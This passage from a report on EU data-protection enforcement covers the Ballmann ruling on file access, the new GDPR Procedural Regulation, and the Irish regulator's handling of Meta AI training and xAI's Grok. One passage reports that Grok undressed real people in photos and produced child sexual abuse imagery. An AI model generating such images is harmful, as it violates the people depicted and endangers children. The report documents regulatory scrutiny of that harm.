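The General Court of the European Union considered part of this dispute in *Lisa Ballmann v European Data Protection Board* (2025). On 25 May 2018, noyb filed a complaint against Facebook on behalf of Lisa Ballmann, an Austrian resident. She received the DPC's draft decision in 2021, but after a disagreement over confidentiality she had no further part in the procedure. Unlike Meta, she could not comment on the other authorities' objections.

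The dispute went to the Board, which refused to hear her because its ruling was unlikely to affect her adversely. After the case ended, she asked for the Board's file, and the Board refused on the same ground. It argued, with Meta's support, that access to a file is part of the right of defence and belongs only to people whom a decision could harm.

On 16 July 2025 the General Court of the European Union annulled that refusal. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU body takes a measure that would affect them adversely. It also gives every person a right of access to "his or her file", which does not depend on there being such a measure. The judges found that the Board's file was also Ballmann's file, since her complaint had started the process and she had a direct interest in the result. She was entitled to check whether the Board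 had considered her arguments, and to use the file to decide whether to go to court.

The ruling supports noyb on an important point, because the judges did not accept that a person must be at risk of an unfavourable decision to have a legitimate interest in the file. Yet Article 24 of the new regulation sets much the same condition for complainants. Parliament and the Council had agreed on the text a month before the judgment and kept the condition when they adopted the regulation that autumn.

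Article 24 may still be lawful despite Ballmann's victory. The General Court held that specific rules can limit the right of access, and noted that the GDPR contained none for complainants who wanted the Board's file. The Procedural Regulation now has such rules, although Article 24 deals with the file that the lead authority assembles and does not clearly cover the Board's own. Any limit must also be proportionate under the Charter. Ballmann relied on a part of the Charter that binds EU bodies such as the Board, so her victory does not automatically give complainants access to the DPC's files.

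The judges also did not put complainants on an equal footing with companies. Ballmann was not asking for a hearing, and the judges accepted that a complainant is not a formal party to the procedure before the Board. The recitals' basic distinction therefore still stands after the ruling, but its use to limit access to the file remains open to challenge.

### The annulment action that noyb threatened

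In May 2025 noyb threatened to ask the EU courts to annul the regulation, but it does not appear to have done so. The time limit for a direct action ended in early March 2026, less than three months after the regulation appeared in the Official Journal. In its annual report, published later that year, noyb mentions no such case and promises only to monitor how the regulation works from April 2027.

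A direct action would have been difficult anyway. A private organisation can challenge EU legislation this way only if the law concerns it directly and individually, and a general law on complaints hardly singles out noyb. A complainant who cannot access a file could still argue before a national court that Article 24 violates the Charter, and that court could then ask the Court of Justice to rule on whether the article is valid.

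## Urgent measures and inquiries opened by regulators, with Meta AI and Grok as the examples

### Meta AI: from pause to launch

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train the language model behind its Meta AI assistant on public content that adults in Europe had posted on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC raised concerns. On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked the authorities there to use the urgency procedure, arguing that Meta needed people's consent and that letting them opt out was not enough. Users had until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. On 14 June the DPC announced that Meta had paused the plan.

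The Data Protection Commission (DPC) attributed the pause to its "intensive engagement" with Meta in a short statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). Hamburg's data protection commissioner had backed the DPC. The complaints and the regulators' pressure came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more. Meta stopped about three months after first telling the DPC of its plans, and no authority had to issue a decision.

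On 4 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the Board for an opinion on AI models, hoping for a common European position. The Board delivered Opinion 28/2024 that December. It covers three questions:

- **Does a trained model contain personal data?** A company can call its model anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get personal data out of it, whether by a deliberate attack or an ordinary prompt.
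- **Can a company train a model without consent?** It can rely on its "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal bases, if the interest is lawful and real, the training requires the data, and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. Authorities should consider whether people could have expected this use of their data, and whether safeguards such as an easy way to object reduce the harm.
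- **What follows from unlawful training?** If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may also make its later use unlawful. If the company has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

The Board did not approve any particular model, so each authority still has to apply these criteria to the company it is examining. If an authority does not follow an opinion, another authority or the Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision, but criteria this general make it hard to prove that an authority has departed from them. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law from November 2025, would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It would also allow some residual sensitive data in training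 sets. Parliament and the Council would both have to agree to the proposal.

After the opinion, Meta revised its plan and set 27 May 2025 as the new start date. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) collected comments from the other authorities and made recommendations. Meta simplified its objection form, gave users more notice, and updated its filters for training data and outputs. The DPC did not declare the training lawful. It required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked and expected the report in October 2025.

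Two attempts to stop the launch failed in the last week before it. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, but the court refused on 23 May. After a preliminary examination, the judges thought Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who is responsible for Meta's German office, had opened an urgency procedure to block training on German users' data for three months. He dropped it within days of the ruling because he preferred a common European approach, and Meta started training as planned.

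The DPC announced no inquiry into Meta AI in 2025, and no authority appears to have decided noyb's complaints from 2024.

### Grok: a court case, two inquiries and another pause

Grok is a chatbot and family of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on the social network X. The DPC is X's lead authority. On 7 May 2024, X began using European users' public posts to train Grok. It added safeguards only months later, and not for all users at once.

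In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which allows it to request an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting the use of data when people urgently need protection. No lead authority had taken such a step before, according to the DPC's statement *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 8 August X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed up to 1 August. On 4 September it made that undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case. The Journal reported that X also had to delete the posts.

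The settlement ended the case without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. Deleting posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them, and the judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, had remarked in August that X seemed to be already using the data to train the first version of Grok.

On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an own-initiative inquiry into whether X had used public posts lawfully and transparently. The inquiry covers only posts controlled by X's Irish company, so it examines a small part of how xAI trained Grok.

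Then, around the turn of 2026, X users discovered that Grok would undress real people in photos. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry on 17 February. Among other things, it is examining whether X built data protection into the feature and assessed the risks to people, as the GDPR requires before high-risk processing begins. X could therefore have broken the rules before anyone created an image, even if it later added effective filters.

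The European Commission is investigating the images separately under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026, when the DPC's inquiry was in its tenth month.

The latest dispute concerns Grok Bot, X's AI agent. The DPC asked X to stop training models on information the agent had gathered about other people, and X confirmed it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on reporting by POLITICO. An agent with access to someone's inbox can read messages from people who have never used the agent and don't know it is there.

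On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train models on private messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), it said such training was "not compliant with the GDPR". The DPC reached this unusually clear position after only weeks of talks. But the companies have given commitments, and the DPC has not issued a formal decision that a court could review or that would bind other companies.

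### Fast requests and slow decisions

| Step | Started | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about Meta's training plan | March 2024 | Pause on 14 June 2024 | About 3 months |
| Court application on Grok | 8 August 2024 | Permanent undertaking on 4 September 2024 | Under 4 weeks |
| Request for the Board's opinion | 4 September 2024 | Opinion in December 2024 | About 3½ months |
| Inquiry into Grok's training data | 11 April 2025 | No published decision | Nearly 20 months so far |
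| Inquiry into Grok's sexualised images | 17 February 2026 | No published decision | More than 9 months so far |

The quick results all came from steps that did not require the DPC to prove an infringement. To impose a fine, it has to establish the facts, hear the company, consult the other authorities and write a decision that will survive an appeal.

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists four final decisions that year, none of them against a provider of generative AI. The largest concerned TikTok's transfers of user data to China. Italy's Garante, by contrast, has fined OpenAI, though a Rome court annulled that fine, and in 2025 it imposed a €5 million fine on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. It did not act as lead authority in either case.

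Twenty months is not long compared with the Google inquiry, or even under the new rules. If the 15-month limit had applied to the first Grok inquiry from the day it opened, the draft decision would have been due in July 2026, or in July 2027 with a full extension.

The DPC's workload is also growing. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and noted that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complex. It had 295 staff at the end of that year and a budget of about €29 million, and the Procedural Regulation sets deadlines for it without providing additional staff.

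### How authorities use the urgency procedure

The urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR is the main way for other authorities to act when they think the lead authority is too slow. An authority can use it to take provisional measures for up to three months, but must immediately explain them to the other authorities, the Board and the Commission. If it then asks for an urgent opinion or binding decision, the Board must adopt it within two weeks by a simple majority.

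Urgency is hard to prove. In May 2021 Hamburg's commissioner banned Facebook from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes, and asked the Board to extend the ban to all of Europe. In July the Board refused because it did not find the case urgent enough. Norway's authority succeeded in 2023. That July it temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and in October the Board instructed the DPC to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. By then Meta had still not complied with earlier DPC decisions, which found that it lacked a valid legal basis.

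An authority concerned about AI training will rarely have such a decision to rely on. It also has to act before the training starts, because a later ban leaves the trained model in place. Hamburg opened its procedure against Meta AI in time, but it would have had to defend the procedure just after a German court had ruled in Meta's favour.

The GDPR already presumes urgency when an authority formally asks another for assistance and receives no answer within a month. The requesting authority can then take provisional measures without proving that the matter is urgent. A similar rule covers requests for joint investigations. Authorities can still use both rules in the pending Grok inquiries, though the DPC can avoid the presumption by answering on time.

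### What happens when an extended deadline passes

Article 12 of the Procedural Regulation adds a presumption of urgency for late draft decisions. When the lead authority extends its 15-month deadline, any authority concerned can tell it that people need protection sooner. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, an authority that gave this warning can take provisional measures in its own country without having to prove urgency. An authority that gave no warning can still use the ordinary urgency procedure, but it must prove urgency.

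The first case could come in the summer of 2029. If someone complains about a chatbot on 3 April 2027, the first day the new deadlines can apply, and the lead authority confirms its competence almost immediately and takes the full extension, the 27 months end in early July 2029. If the authorities use all twelve weeks allowed for transferring the complaint and confirming competence, the period ends in late September. A dispute over the scope of the investigation would delay it further.

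The date can also be earlier, because an extension may be shorter than 12 months. A lead authority that asked for only one extra month and missed the new date could face provisional measures after 16 months.

The European Parliament and Council tied the presumption of urgency to an extension, so it does not arise if the lead authority lets the first 15 months pass without extending them. This gives the authority an odd incentive to miss the deadline silently rather than openly ask for more time. A complainant could still use the missed deadline in court, and other authorities could try to prove urgency in the usual way, but the legislators would have done better to attach the presumption to any missed deadline.

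Even when the presumption works as intended, it comes late for AI cases. xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, 20 months later. After 27 months, an authority would probably be acting on a complaint about a model the company had already replaced several times. The authority could still restrict the current chatbot in its country if the problem persisted, but it could no longer prevent the training that led to the complaint.

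The presumption may never apply to own-initiative inquiries, because without a complaint they seem to have no 15-month deadline for the lead authority to extend or miss. If a scandal like the one over Grok's images happened after April 2027, an affected person would therefore have good reason to file a complaint, even if the DPC had already opened an inquiry.

A complaint would also give the other authorities more influence over the scope of the investigation, because the lead authority has to take unresolved disputes over scope to the Board only in complaint-based cases. Without a complaint, an authority that wanted the DPC to examine all of Grok's training data, not only posts on X, might have to wait for the draft decision and object then.

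### Urgent requests to the Board, and the pending cases

Articles 31 to 33 govern authorities' urgent requests to the Board. Article 31 covers requests for an urgent opinion after an authority has taken provisional measures, and Article 32 covers requests for an urgent binding decision. Both kinds of request must include a summary of the facts, the measures taken and the reasons final measures cannot wait. For a binding decision, the authority must also send any evidence it has gathered and, if it is not the lead authority, the lead authority's views.

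The authority must make its request at least four weeks before its provisional measures expire. If an authority banned a chatbot feature from 3 May to 3 August 2027, it would have to apply by 6 July. The Board's chair would have a week, until 13 July, to register a complete request. If the Board's two weeks started then, it would decide by 27 July. If the Board called for final measures, the responsible authority would have one week to adopt them before the ban ended. This tight schedule should prevent a gap in which the company could turn the feature back on.

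The new presumption lets an authority act in its own country for three months, but it does not apply when the authority seeks a binding decision on final measures. The authority must still explain why those measures are urgent. Article 32 makes an exception if another authority failed to answer a formal request for assistance or a joint investigation, but not if it missed the deadline for a draft decision. The lead authority could therefore be more than two years into a case, miss its extended deadline, and still convince the Board that a permanent ban is not urgent.

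Under Article 33, an authority that has not taken provisional measures itself can go directly to the Board if it believes that the responsible authority has failed to act despite an urgent need. It must explain the danger and include the responsible authority's views.

These three articles will apply to the Grok inquiries if an authority makes its request after 2 April 2027, because the transitional rule depends on the date of the request, not the age of the case. The presumption in Article 12 cannot apply to these inquiries. Authorities can already make urgent requests under the GDPR, so the three articles give them little new power over the pending cases, but they do provide a clearer timetable and a fixed list of the information the Board needs.

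### Can early talks replace fines?

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) responds to criticism of slow enforcement by saying that it can change a product before anyone uses it. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss their plans with a DPC unit for multinational technology firms, and the unit tries to identify serious risks before launch. These discussions are separate from complaints and inquiries.

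The report tracks the number of these discussions about AI each year, the types of technology involved and the most common issues in the DPC's recommendations. It finds that the number of discussions rose significantly over the five years, partly because of generative AI. These figures show how busy the unit was and what worried it, but not how many of the changes companies would have made anyway, whether the changes protected people, or whether a credible threat of a fine would have achieved more.

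Meta's users got a simpler objection form before AI training began, while Google's users waited almost eight years from the first complaints for a decision about location tracking. LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025 that it wanted to train AI models on members' data from that November. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) reports that the DPC identified risks and made recommendations during those months. A fine could not have improved Meta's or LinkedIn's product before its launch.

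But this approach depends on companies consulting the DPC early and waiting for an answer. X trained Grok on people's posts before its safeguards were ready, and the DPC had to apply to a court to stop it, even after what the DPC called extensive engagement. Two years later, X had again used questionable data for training before the DPC intervened. A company has little reason to ask first if it expects only to be asked to stop, particularly if it can keep the model it has already trained.

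Critics mainly object that talks leave the legal question open. noyb wanted the authorities to decide whether Meta could train on people's posts without consent. The DPC instead helped Meta make it easier to object, which does little for someone who never sees the notice or who appears in another person's public photo. EDRi warned in July 2025 that the new regulation could entrench old enforcement problems. Vergnolle, writing about the Digital Services Act, asks what regulators can achieve in more contested cases if they cannot enforce the law against sexual images of children.

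Regulation would work best if early talks were used to prevent harm and decisions were issued when a company ignores those talks or the law is unclear. So far the DPC has mostly relied on talks. The Grok inquiries are its chance to issue decisions, because they concern training and images that no earlier talks prevented.

The Procedural Regulation covers complaints and investigations, so it will not make talks between a company and a regulator before a launch more open. Those talks will still have no deadline, no complainant with a right to be heard and no draft decision to which other authorities can object. The DPC asked the other authorities for comments on Meta's plans, but the new rules will not require it to do so the next time a company brings it a product before launch.
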